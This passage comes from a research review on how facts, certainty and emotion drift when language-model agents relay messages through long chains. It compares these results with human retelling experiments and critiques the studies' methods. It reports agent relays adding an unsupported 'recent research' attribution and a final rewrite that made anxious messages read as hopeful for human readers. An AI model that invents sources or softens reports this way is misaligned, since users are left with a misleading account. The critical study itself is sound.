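Toxicity converged fastest, falling to a narrow peak near zero. Its attractors were 0.13 to 0.36 stronger than those for positivity and 0.24 to 0.47 stronger than those for length. Rephrasing largely preserved the initial spread of positivity, while the two open-ended tasks changed it more and had attractors at more positive values. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

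For example, one starting text was an angry comment to someone who had accused the writer of lying and belittled the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer still ended the friendship over the accusation and the remarks about Vietnam, but in the tone of a formal letter. When GPT-3.5 instead continued the text 50 times, the result was a tribute to a dead friend. In the chain where the task was to take inspiration from the text, it became general advice about authentic relationships.

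The strongest attraction thus came from tasks that let a model abandon the subject. The facts changed too, so this is not framing drift. Rephrasing is closer to a handoff, but the final comment had still lost the original's quotations and its details about an air base, and the researchers didn't check which facts survived. An agent asked to pass on "the important parts" of a message has more freedom than one asked to rephrase it, so attraction in handoffs may well be stronger than the rephrasing results suggest.

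The experiment does support testing models over several hops. Scores after one hop often differed from scores later in the chain, though less often under rephrasing. For one text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first hop, but Llama's was much less toxic by the ninth hop. A developer who tested only the first output would have picked the more toxic model for a long chain.

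Mixing models made the outcome harder to predict. When Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B worked in the same chains, the attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models alone. Systems that combine models from several companies may therefore need testing as a whole.

A straight line also can't describe everything that happened. Positivity in the Llama chains split into two clusters, and a fitted line would give only one attractor even if the texts were converging on two. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 700 runs of loops alternating between images and text ended in just 12 dominant visual motifs. Some chains also changed abruptly. In one that continued a text about a board game, Mistral-7B's output went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single hop. Perez and colleagues removed such hashtags before their main analysis and reported them separately.

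### Could noisy scores imitate an attractor?

A slope below 1 can appear even if no agent changes the tone. Suppose a score equals the text's true tone plus an error, and each rewording produces a new error because the scoring software is sensitive to word choice. An unusually high score probably includes a positive error, which the restatement is unlikely to repeat. High scores will therefore tend to fall and low scores to rise, an effect known as regression to the mean.

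If the tone never changes, the expected slope is

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{tone})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{tone}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If errors account for 20 percent of the variance in the starting scores, the slope is 0.8, and the formula gives an attractor with a strength of 0.2 at the average score of the starting texts. This problem could have affected the results of Perez and colleagues because they selected texts by their scores, including extreme ones.

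As a check, they estimated the attractors from only the first ten hops and compared the predictions with the texts after 50. They judged by eye, without quantifying the agreement, that the scores had moved towards the predicted positions and had narrowed more where the predicted attractor was stronger. The check was meant to test their estimates in general, not measurement noise in particular.

Still, noise should have most of its effect at the first rewording, when the errors in the selected texts disappear. It can't easily explain changes that continue after the first hop, or the collapse of toxicity into a narrow peak. The evidence for a real pull is weaker for positivity under rephrasing, where the scores changed little and a small estimated pull could be partly noise. Comparing the slopes after 1, 10 and 50 hops would be a more direct test, because the slope would fall steadily under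 a real pull but stay the same under noise alone.

### Later models

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may have different attractors. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral, but six models are too few to establish a trend towards weaker attraction. The closest later test, by Ghafouri and Ferrara, used the much newer Gemini 3 Flash and a more realistic instruction to share information with another agent. It also found convergence, but it tested only one model.

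In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times in a row and recorded when a sentence recurred word for word. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it soon began repeating earlier sentences. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." When the models chose words partly at random, as deployed systems often do, they produced many more distinct sentences. Some sentences still recurred even when GPT-4o-mini took turns with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash.

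A chain can stabilize without converging on the same value as other chains. The Qwen chain stopped producing new sentences while staying close to its starting point. If every text did this, the slope $s$ would be close to 1 and framing would hardly drift. The results from Geng and colleagues therefore show that wording can stabilize, but not that different accounts end up with the same tone.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes another telephone game, with 15 agents in each chain and 20 starting texts. Some agents had to relay the message "as accurately as possible," while others received no instruction about accuracy. This comparison is useful for anyone writing handoff prompts, but the outcome measure was embedding similarity, which is a poor guide to framing.

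### Convergence on what learners already expect

Research on human learning may explain where attractors come from. In iterated learning, each person learns from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes learners who combine the examples with a prior, the probabilities they assign to different possibilities before seeing any data. If all learners share a prior and choose a hypothesis at random in proportion to its updated probability, the chain converges on the prior, and the original examples eventually have no influence.

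This happens because once a chain's hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to do so. If a hypothesis is drawn from the prior, examples are generated from it, and a learner chooses a hypothesis in light of those examples, the learner's choices also follow the prior when averaged over all the examples that could have been generated.

Xu and Griffiths tested the idea with pictures of fish. They trained two groups of people on fish with average widths of 3.66 and 4.72 centimeters, then had each group pass widths down a chain from memory. The first participants in both groups reproduced an average of about 4.2 centimeters. By the eighteenth participant, the averages had separated in the direction expected from their training, to 3.20 and 3.68 centimeters. But both were well below the trained averages, so the prior from the training was not the only influence.

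The pull toward the prior can be small at each step. In *Comparing serial reproduction and serial prediction of random walk*, Huang and Busemeyer (2023) had people reproduce the heights of pictured missiles and estimated the prior's weight in each reproduction at about 0.07. At that weight, about 27 percent of the original distance from the prior would remain after 18 people.

The theorem may not apply to language models, so a model's attractor is not necessarily its prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses iterated learning to study models' expectations but notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The result also depends on learners choosing hypotheses in proportion to their probability. Learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate a bias instead of reproducing it. *Do Language Models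 Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for identifying which of these two decision rules a model follows.

Perez and colleagues avoid the assumption by defining an attractor only through the observed scores. Their results also suggest that an attractor depends on the task as well as the model. The attractor for positivity was 0.11 to 0.47 points higher when models took inspiration from a text than when they rephrased it. But wording each instruction in five different ways made little difference with Llama-3-8B. A developer who wants to move an attractor would probably have to change the agents' task, not just reword the instructions.

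## What happens to stated certainty

People often pass on a claim without passing on how reliable it is. The "4 percent rule" for retirement savings began as a finding in a 1994 paper. The paper's author had warned that the data were unrepresentative, and later expressed surprise at how quickly others dropped the caveats. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (2025), Graeber, Noy and Roth tested whether people typically omit this kind of information. Their experiments cover only one retelling, but they provide a human baseline for comparison with the chains of language models that other researchers have studied.

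### People keep the claim and drop its reliability

In the main experiment, 540 people in the United States listened to two spoken forecasts of 60 to 90 seconds each, one about house prices in an unnamed city and one about the revenue of an unnamed retailer. They then recorded their own versions as voice messages. The researchers varied whether the original speaker predicted higher or lower growth and whether the forecast sounded reliable. To vary reliability, they changed only certainty words, such as "definitely" and "possibly," in some recordings, and also changed the speaker's fluency, credentials and sources in others. Participants had a reason to be faithful to the original, since one in ten could win $20, and the odds improved the more closely their message's effect on listeners' beliefs matched the original's.

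Two human coders and a language model found the direction of the forecast in 87 to 95 percent of the messages, but some sign of its reliability in only 30 to 45 percent. Longer messages weren't much more likely to include such a sign. Among messages of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, the coders and the model agreed that one was present in only about 20 percent.

Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling, then judged what the original speaker had predicted and how reliable the prediction was. Among those who heard the originals, average judgments of the high and low forecasts were 1.37 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). Retelling reduced that gap by just over a third, to 0.88. It reduced the gap in judged reliability between reliable and unreliable forecasts by about 90 percent, from 1.18 to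 0.12. Retellings that never mentioned reliability account for only 30 to 50 percent of the difference between the two losses, because retellings that did mention it often kept only some of the original cues.

Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones seem less so, by a similar amount. On average, forecasts did not seem more reliable after retelling. People who heard the original forecasts changed their own expectations about twice as much after a reliable one as after an unreliable one. When people heard a retelling instead, both kinds had almost the same effect.

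Graeber and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The loss of reliability was still 89 percent when confidence was stated as a number, either 10 or 90 percent. Participants understood that reliability mattered, and rated it about as useful for winning the bonus as the direction of the forecast. Reliability also didn't seem harder to convey than direction. When 97 other people could choose which of the two they would be paid for conveying, 62 percent chose reliability. The participants hadn't forgotten it either, because after the recording they could tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones as well as people who had just heard the forecasts.

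The remaining explanation is that reliability doesn't come to mind while people are speaking. Psychologists distinguish free recall, in which people report whatever occurs to them, from cued recall, in which a prompt points to a particular item. Retelling a forecast is mostly free recall. In a further experiment, 244 people recorded their messages while looking at a reminder, in large red type, to convey both the prediction and its reliability. Nearly 80 percent of their messages mentioned reliability, and the loss of reliability was 39 percent, compared with 65 percent under the same incentives without the reminder. But the loss of direction rose from 40 to 53 percent, possibly because people talked about reliability instead.

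Everyday conversation may train people to leave out how reliable their information is. In a large collection of British conversations, a language model identified 70,974 questions, of which only 102 asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Expressions of confidence such as "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" also fit any topic, so a speaker can easily confuse one forecast's reliability with another's.

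A language model doesn't work from memory, but it could still produce the same pattern if being asked to pass on information makes it focus on the claim.

### A news article after a hundred hops

In all their experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara gave every Gemini 3 Flash agent in a chain the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." After the last of the 100 hops, one more copy of the model rewrote the message for "a human reader," which let them check whether writing for people restored anything the chain had lost.

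Their Study 1 began with an invented 195-word article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 elements in it, including names, dates, amounts, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 of them, or 34 percent, remained after 100 hops. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 hops, and the final rewrite for a human reader restored almost nothing.

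The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities also lasted well. About a third of the dates and vote counts survived. Quotations and hedges disappeared much sooner, with half of the chains losing them within one to three handoffs, so even a system with three handoffs could be affected.

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the result as "certainty inflation," because facts often remained after the hedges qualifying them were lost. The evidence in Study 1 is thin, since the article had only two tracked hedges. In one, a councilman who opposed the project warned that its budget was "likely to increase." The other, in which the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about competing priorities, is hardly a hedge.

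The final version that the researchers later showed to readers still expresses doubt. It mentions a "high probability" of delays and "potential budget overruns of up to 40%." But it no longer mentions the councilman, who in the article cited a 40 percent overrun on a parks project in 2019 as a warning. The final version turns that figure into an unattributed forecast for the libraries. It also dates the start of work to January 2024, although the article gave no year. These are changes of fact, so they don't count as framing drift, but they make one politician's objection look like a neutral risk assessment.

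The main objection to Study 1 is that its instruction encouraged omissions. It asked 100 agents in a row for the important parts, and an agent that left out a quotation was following that instruction. The messages shrank to about 50 words, a quarter of the original length, but kept a third of the tracked elements, so the final versions contained more of these elements per word than the article did. Study 1 therefore tests repeated selection rather than faithful paraphrase, and relays with more precise instructions can be nearly lossless.

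Still, many agents have to choose which details to keep, because their job is to summarize for another agent. This makes it worrying that hedges were among the first details to be lost. *LProp* (2026) warns that when a handoff keeps a result but omits its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) proposes adding a signal of doubt, taken from the agent's internal state, to the handoff so that conveying doubt doesn't depend on wording alone.

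### Ten levels of confidence

In Study 2, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested certainty directly, using ten texts they wrote about artificial sweeteners and weight, each about 55 to 60 words long. The texts were meant to contain the same facts but differ in assertiveness, which the researchers scored from 0 to 10. The most cautious text called the link "speculative," while the most confident called weight loss a "biological certainty." The researchers ran 100 chains from each text, with the same instruction as before.

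At the start, the highest and lowest scores were 4.81 points apart. After 100 hops, the ten averages were all around 4.4, within 0.60 points of one another. The four most hedged texts had risen by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five most assertive had fallen by 1.29 to 2.60. The gap between the more cautious half of the texts and the more confident half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. This convergence is the behavior of an attractor, which Perez and colleagues had looked for in toxicity and positivity.

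The assertive texts moved further than the hedged ones, which Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret as a stronger penalty for overclaiming. A simpler explanation is a pull toward 4.4 that is equally strong from both sides. The most assertive text started 2.8 points above 4.4 and the most hedged one 2.0 points below it, so such a pull would also have moved the assertive text further.

The same instruction can make one text firmer and another softer. This may be partly because hedges and intensifiers are equally easy to cut. "Perhaps" and "undeniably" both add little to the content of a claim, so an agent looking for the important parts can drop either. Both cuts leave a plain statement, which is firmer than the version with "perhaps" and softer than the version with "undeniably." The model may also rewrite every text in the measured tone of an encyclopedia or a briefing. The experiment can't separate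 these explanations, and both may be true.

In the final versions, the content had changed as well as the tone. One assertive text called it "an irrefutable fact" that sweeteners cut calories and cause weight loss. After the chain, only one sentence remained, saying that people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight. The claim about what sweeteners do had become a description of what people use them for, which is easier to state without exaggeration.

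In a more troubling change, a passing speculation in one of the hedged texts became a research finding, though the source mentioned no such research. The original called any connection to weight "merely hypothetical" and added that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere." The final version attributes its message to "recent research" and describes the calorie savings as "typically offset" by later eating, though it still calls the overall effect inconclusive.

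Two texts can therefore have similar assertiveness scores but opposite messages. One final version casts doubt on sweeteners and the other presents them as a normal way to manage weight. The ten starting texts also differed in their facts, at least by the strict test of comparing their atomic facts. Only one raised the possibility of shifting preferences, and only the most extreme claimed that sweeteners had "eliminated the need for sugar entirely," so some of the convergence in tone must reflect changes in the facts.

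Softening an absurdly confident text improves it, but giving strong and weak claims the same level of confidence does harm, because the next agent can no longer tell which claims deserve more trust. Graeber and colleagues found a similar loss in people, whose retellings made reliable and unreliable forecasts seem almost equally reliable. Their result casts doubt on Ghafouri and Ferrara's claim that human telephone games typically distort information in one direction, while their model moved it in two. However, Graeber and colleagues measured listeners' impressions, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the text.

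Study 2 used one model, one instruction and one topic. It scored the texts only at every tenth hop, so its results don't show how far certainty moves in the first few hops, which matter most for systems with short chains.

### Readers' reactions

For each of their experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either original texts or the versions the chains produced. Readers of the original library article answered four factual questions correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for readers of the final version.

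Most of that drop came from two of the four questions, about how many jobs the project would create and who had called its timeline unrealistic. The final version contained neither answer, so a reader who didn't guess could score at most 50 percent. Of these readers, 78 percent correctly answered the question about cost, and 88 percent correctly answered the one about the level of public support.

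Other participants rated two of the sweetener texts on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Hedged text, original | Hedged text, after the chain | Assertive text, original | Assertive text, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
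| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Credibility rose for both texts, although readers became no more willing to use sweeteners. The drop in correct answers and the rise in credibility come from different texts, so the experiments don't show that chains make a single message both less informative and more trusted.

The originals were also easy to improve on. Few readers would trust a text that calls its own subject "merely hypothetical" or its results "beyond question," and almost any editor would have toned both down. A moderately worded original would have been a fairer comparison. Participants also saw only one final version of each text, so the ratings may depend on what that version contained. The final version of the hedged text, for example, included the invented reference to recent research, which may have made the author seem more credible.

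### Chains of translation

Translation avoids the main objection to Study 1, because a translator is supposed to keep everything. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. The documents came from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, 150 of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the individual statements in each version against the original.

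Translating through French, German or Dutch lost few facts, while Thai lost the most. For news articles, facts disappeared roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French, with both models. Stricter prompts and less random word choice reduced the loss but didn't prevent it.

In one Thai chain, the original story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, and there had been an explosion. The last version is as matter-of-fact as the first, so a later agent would find no hedge to suggest that the story had become unreliable. Certainty and factual accuracy therefore need separate checks, because keeping the original's certainty can mislead when the facts have changed. These models are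 old and small, and current ones may well preserve more of the original.

*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) follows 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation out of English and back, in 17 configurations that vary the languages, the models and the arrangement of the chain. Overall, the wording shifted towards certainty. Hedges became less common, while evidential markers, which indicate the basis for a claim, and factive markers, which present a claim as true, became more common. For example, "knew" is factive in "the company knew that the change was risky."

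This seems to conflict with Study 2, where certainty converged from both directions, but ordinary news articles may start out less certain than the level translation pulls them towards. Without overconfident starting texts, it is hard to tell whether translation pulls certainty towards a particular level (an attractor) or steadily increases it. The tasks also differ, and a model may have one attractor for translating and another for selecting the important parts.

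Counting markers is an imperfect way to measure certainty, because an evidential phrase such as "according to the council" can make a claim look better supported but can also distance the writer from it.

The chains also made active verbs less common and nouns made from verbs, such as "deployment," more common. Passive phrases that name the doer, such as "deployed by an engineer," declined disproportionately. In the outage report, these changes would draw attention away from the engineer, which is the opposite of the drift in the invented example.

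### Paraphrase without selection

The experiments by Belem and colleagues come closest to directly answering the objection about selection, because the researchers did not ask the models to pick out the important parts. Most of the five models in the main experiment raised the certainty of a sentence 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Differences in length didn't fully explain the effect.

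The results also depended on how certain the original was. When rewriting scientific findings, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the least certain sentences and lowered that of 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. For radiology reports, the corresponding figures were 25 to 30 percent and, except for Llama 3.3, less than 16 percent. The models thus shifted certainty in both directions even without an instruction to select, but the upward shift was stronger. Some of the upward shift may not come from an attractor, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model also raised the certainty of about 20 percent of the findings that were already confident.

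Belem and colleagues asked the models separately about the scientific claims and found no meaningful relation between the answers and the changes in certainty, so a model's agreement with a claim does not seem to explain why it strengthens that claim. The models may have learned the style of science journalism, which tends to drop hedges, or the cause may be training that rewards decisive answers. These experiments do not directly support either explanation.

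The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase, and the share of sentences that were more certain than the original then leveled off. For radiology sentences, that share kept growing. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent after one paraphrase to 40 percent after five, while the share that had become less certain hardly changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of certainty and uncertainty per 100 words, so there may have been more hedges left for the models to remove.

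Even this growth was slower than repeated, independent changes would produce. If each paraphrase raised the certainty of a fifth of the still unchanged sentences, and no change was reversed, the share after five would be 67 percent ($1 - 0.8^5$). Some sentences therefore seem to resist the change, or later paraphrases undo part of it. Scientific findings may also have kept gaining certainty during their plateau, because the measure counts how many sentences became more certain than the original, not by how much. A sentence that gains certainty at the first hop and again at the third counts only once.

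A reminder helps models less than it helped the people who recorded voice messages. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, certainty changed in 40 percent of scientific findings when models paraphrased them, down from 51 percent, and in 42 percent when models rewrote them as news, down from 64 percent. The instruction about certainty mainly made models raise and lower certainty about equally often. In a long chain, the average certainty of many claims could therefore stay close to the source's while individual claims became much more or less certain.

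## What happens to emotion and alarm

People who retold a forecast usually kept the prediction but dropped the signs of how reliable it was. Emotion can last longer than those signs. In several experiments, people who retold a message lost most of its facts but passed on much of the feeling it had given them, and sometimes strengthened that feeling.

### Alarm in a chain of conversations

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied conversations about triclosan, a common antibacterial agent with uncertain health risks. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles that took different views of the chemical, then discussed it with a second person. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on, for up to ten people.

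The researchers separated the content of a conversation from its "signal." The content was the set of facts and anecdotes that came up, out of 61 found across all the chains. The signal was the share of negative sentences among those that took a positive or negative view of triclosan.

Most of the content soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen came up again in the next conversation, and three reached the end of the chain, all of them distorted. The chains also diverged in subject. On average, 53 percent of the information in one chain did not appear in another at the first position, compared with 87 percent at the tenth. One chain ended up focusing on protests by Greenpeace, another on breast-feeding.

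Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. In the curves the researchers fitted to the data, the tenth speaker made 24 percent as many negative statements as the first, but only 11 percent as many positive ones. If the first speaker made equal numbers of both, 69 percent of the tenth speaker's would be negative.

These results do not separate framing from selection, because a conversation also becomes more negative when speakers leave out reassuring facts. But information about side effects was no more likely to survive than other kinds, such as personal anecdotes, so part of the shift may have come from the judgments speakers added to the facts. The experiment may also have encouraged alarm, since all participants first answered a question about how dangerous they thought chemicals in food and cosmetics were.

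### How one person's worry reaches the next

Moussaïd and colleagues explain the rise as a loop. A listener's concern moves towards the tone of the message. When the listener becomes the speaker, they keep and add statements that fit their own level of concern, which changes the message for the next person. If $\alpha_0$ is the listener's concern before the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the negative share of the message, the new level of concern is

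$$\alpha = \alpha_0 + s(\sigma - \alpha_0).$$

The researchers estimated the influence $s$ at 0.45, which means listeners move a little less than halfway from their own view to the one expressed in the message.

Suppose that everyone in a chain starts with a concern of 0.65, the average in the researchers' simulations, and that the first message contains ten positive and ten negative statements. This message lowers the first listener's concern to 0.58. But the listener is still more worried than not, so they are more likely to replace a positive statement with a negative one than the reverse. If they do, the next person hears nine positive and eleven negative statements and ends up with a concern of 0.61. After four such edits, the message is 70 percent negative and raises concern to 0.67, above the starting level, even though no one in the chain tried to alarm anyone.

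In the simulations, most messages became almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative after 50 retellings. Even a neutral message in a neutral group could drift toward either extreme, because the loop reinforced random edits. The effect was strongest when everyone started with the same view. The simulations can't show whether the same would happen in a chain of identical copies of one language model, which might share a starting view but might not respond to a message's tone as these people did.

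The drift to extremes appeared only in the simulations. In the experiment, the share of negative statements rose over ten people, and the evidence for each part of the loop is limited. More worried participants tended to filter out positive statements, but the correlation was only 0.25. As evidence that messages influence listeners, the researchers report a correlation of 0.55 between the change in a listener's concern and the gap between the message and the listener's earlier view. Both are calculated by subtracting the earlier view, so they would correlate even if messages had no influence. If the scores for the message, the earlier view and the later view were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would be 0.5.

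### A second look at the original articles

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) provides better evidence of influence. Its 154 participants passed messages along 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The more negative the message a participant received, the more their concern rose, even after accounting for their initial concern and knowledge of the subject. Negative messages also led participants to write negative messages, though those who knew more about the subject wrote less negative ones.

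Jagiello and Hills chose nuclear energy as an example of a "dread risk," a risk people see as uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. Messages about it became more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no significant change. The researchers conclude that dreaded topics gain negativity faster, but their direct test found no significant difference in how the two topics changed along the chain. It is safer to conclude that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall, averaging 74 percent negative statements compared with 65 percent for food additives.

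The study also tested reintroducing the source articles as a remedy. The first person in each chain had read four articles that together gave a balanced account. At the sixth position, every chain split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch received only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also received the original articles.

Seeing the articles again made the messages more accurate, but not clearly less negative. The share of distorted statements was 20 percent, compared with 61 percent in the other branch, and the sixth person added more new statements. In the nuclear chains, sixth participants who had read the articles still wrote more negative messages than first participants, who had read the same articles without anyone else's message. The message they received seems to have influenced what they took from the articles.

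The two branches did not differ significantly in negativity, but with only seven nuclear chains, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the articles. The result does show that correcting the facts in a message and correcting its slant can be separate tasks.

### Surprise without the surprising event

Alarm grew in these chains, but other feelings, such as surprise, can stay level. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (2018) used three short stories, each with seven alternative endings that ranged from predictable to bizarre. In the most surprising version of one story, a student who needs help with an exam finds the answers in a love letter from the teacher. Three people retold each version in turn, and other people rated how surprising the retellings were. The study involved 2,389 people, including the raters and the participants in a repeat of the experiment with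 shorter stories.

By the third retelling, the stories had lost 77 percent of their length and kept only 23.5 percent of their details. But their surprise ratings fell by only about 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 7 at the first retelling, a drop too small for the researchers to be sure of, and then stayed level. The ratings of the original and final versions correlated at 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the story.

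The surprise may have lasted simply because people remembered the ending. About half of the final versions kept it in full, and another 19 percent kept part of it. The other 31 percent lost it altogether, so they are the relevant cases for the claim that feeling can outlast fact. In one, the love letter disappeared, but the student panicked and stole the answer sheet. Readers rated this version 5.9 for surprise, compared with 6.1 for the original. The researchers suggest that people try, perhaps without realizing it, to surprise their audience as much as the story surprised them. An agent that treated an incident report this way might invent a cause dramatic enough to match the report's tone.

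The evidence for this effect is modest. Each of the three story sets had only 24 to 35 retellings that had lost the ending. Among these, the correlation between original and final surprise was 0.46 and 0.43 in two sets but only 0.15 in the third. In a second analysis, which compared the most and least surprising versions of each story, a difference survived in two sets, but one of them was the set with the correlation of 0.15.

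### People and early ChatGPT

The first tests of language models used texts from experiments on people. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found that ChatGPT-3 shared several preferences with human participants. It favored content that was negative, threat-related, social, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically counterintuitive. The researchers suggest that such content is common in the model's training text.

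This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is several generations old. It also concerns which facts a model keeps, not how it words them, so a model could pass on every threat in a report and still describe them all calmly.

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) compared people and an early version of ChatGPT more directly. The study used 116 short stories that people had written to be happy, mildly happy, mildly sad or sad, without explicit emotion words such as "happy." Chains of three people had already retold these stories. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same stories and instructions, and used different accounts so that it had no access to earlier versions.

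Readers' ratings of the story's emotion stayed very stable in both the human and ChatGPT chains, but the wording changed far more in the human chains. At each retelling, 55 to 60 percent of the words and concepts in people's versions were new. ChatGPT shortened the story sharply in its first retelling and changed little after that. Part of this difference comes from the task, because only the people had to write from memory.

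A story's framing can change even when its emotion stays stable. One story describes a lonely older man whose wife is often away looking after a grandchild. In the original, she "insists that she's needed elsewhere," which suggests that she could stay at home. By the third human retelling, she "tries her best" to care for both, but prefers to be with the grandchild because she and her husband fight about politics. ChatGPT's versions keep the man at the center, but they give work as the actual reason his neighbors decline to talk politics, while the original presents it as an excuse. Both changes affect whom a reader would blame, but a rating of how sad the story is might not reflect either one.

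### A job change, relayed a hundred times

In Study 5, Ghafouri and Ferrara sent texts with much stronger emotion through their usual 100-hop chains. The first half of the study used five versions of a social media post about leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle. The flattest begins "I'm changing jobs next month," and the most intense begins "I'M SHAKING." A different language model rated emotional intensity from 1 (purely factual) to 7 (overwhelming).

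| Original post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 hops | Share of the intensity above 1 that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low intensity | 2.30 | 1.06 | 5 percent |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 | 38 percent |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 | 72 percent |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 | 12 percent |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 | 46 percent |

All five posts became less emotional. The two most intense lost more than 3 points and the others no more than 1.33, so Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains selectively suppress strong emotion. But the less intense posts had fewer points to lose. The flattest started at 2.30, so it could lose at most 1.30 before reaching the scale's minimum, and it lost nearly all of that. As a share of what each post could lose, the reduction has no clear relation to the starting intensity.

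There was also only one post at each intensity level, so the wording of individual posts may explain the result. For example, the high-intensity post, whose writer is "thrilled but honestly kind of terrified," ended up less intense than the low-intensity one. Its valence, a rating of how positive the emotion is, fell from 5.89 to 3.01 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Perhaps the agents kept more of the fear than the excitement.

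When one message contained all five posts, presented as coming from different writers, the gap between the most and least intense passages also shrank, from 4.54 points to 1.29. An agent that relays several customers' complaints might similarly hide that one customer is much more upset than the rest.

### Which emotions survive

In the second half of the study, the researchers wrote five strongly emotional posts about the same move, one each for anxiety, anger, joy, hope and disgust. The judge chose which of the five emotions best described each message. The table shows how often it chose the original post's emotion, including after a final rewrite for a human reader.

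| Original emotion | After 10 hops | After 100 hops | After the rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100 percent | 96 percent | 27 percent |
| Anger | 99 percent | 94 percent | 59 percent |
| Joy | 100 percent | 89 percent | 92 percent |
| Hope | 38 percent | 32 percent | 24 percent |
| Disgust | 16 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent |

Hope and disgust mostly gave way to other emotions within the first ten hops, so shorter chains could be affected too. Hope mostly became joy, which is a small change. Disgust became hope in 61 percent of the chains and anxiety in 33 percent.

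Ghafouri and Ferrara argue that basic emotions survive while more complex ones do not. But many psychologists count disgust as a basic emotion, and the posts suggest a simpler explanation. The angry writer says the company forced them out, and the anxious writer lists fears about the move, so a summary of the important parts has to mention what upset them. The disgusted writer mostly insults the old employer, calling it a "putrid hellhole." Without the insults, the post describes someone leaving a bad workplace for a new job, which sounds hopeful. The posts therefore differ in facts as well as tone, and an emotion may last longer when it is tied to an event that agents consider worth reporting.

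The labels also don't show how strong an emotion is. The judge had no "neutral" option, so it had to give even a bland message one of the five labels. The valence ratings rose only from 1.28 to 2.24 on the seven-point scale, which suggests that the remaining anger was still substantial.

### The last step, to a human reader

The anxious messages changed most after the chain had ended, in the final rewrite for a human reader. The rewrite cut the share that the judge labeled anxious from 96 to 27 percent, and the judge now labeled 55 percent hopeful. Anger fell from 94 to 59 percent, while joy hardly changed.

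Some valence figures differ between the paper's tables. After 100 hops, the anxious messages average 2.05 in one table and 2.55 in another, and the disgusted messages average 4.09 and 4.93. The conclusion about anxiety holds with either figure, because the rewrite raised the anxious messages' valence to 5.14, well on the positive side of neutral.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader prompts the model to be helpful, which it associates with being positive. That is plausible, but they did not have a model rewrite the original post for a human reader, so the effect may occur without a chain or may depend on how earlier agents changed the message. Either way, a system in which agents report accurately to one another could still give its user a misleadingly cheerful account, and testing only the messages between agents would not reveal the problem.

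People read either the original or the rewritten versions of the flattest and most intense posts, then rated from 1 to 7 how far each felt like "a genuine expression of the person's feelings". The average fell from 5.25 for the original to 3.72 for the rewrite of the flat post, and from 6.02 to 4.74 for the intense one. Readers of the rewritten versions also felt less connected to the writer and said they understood the writer's feelings less well.

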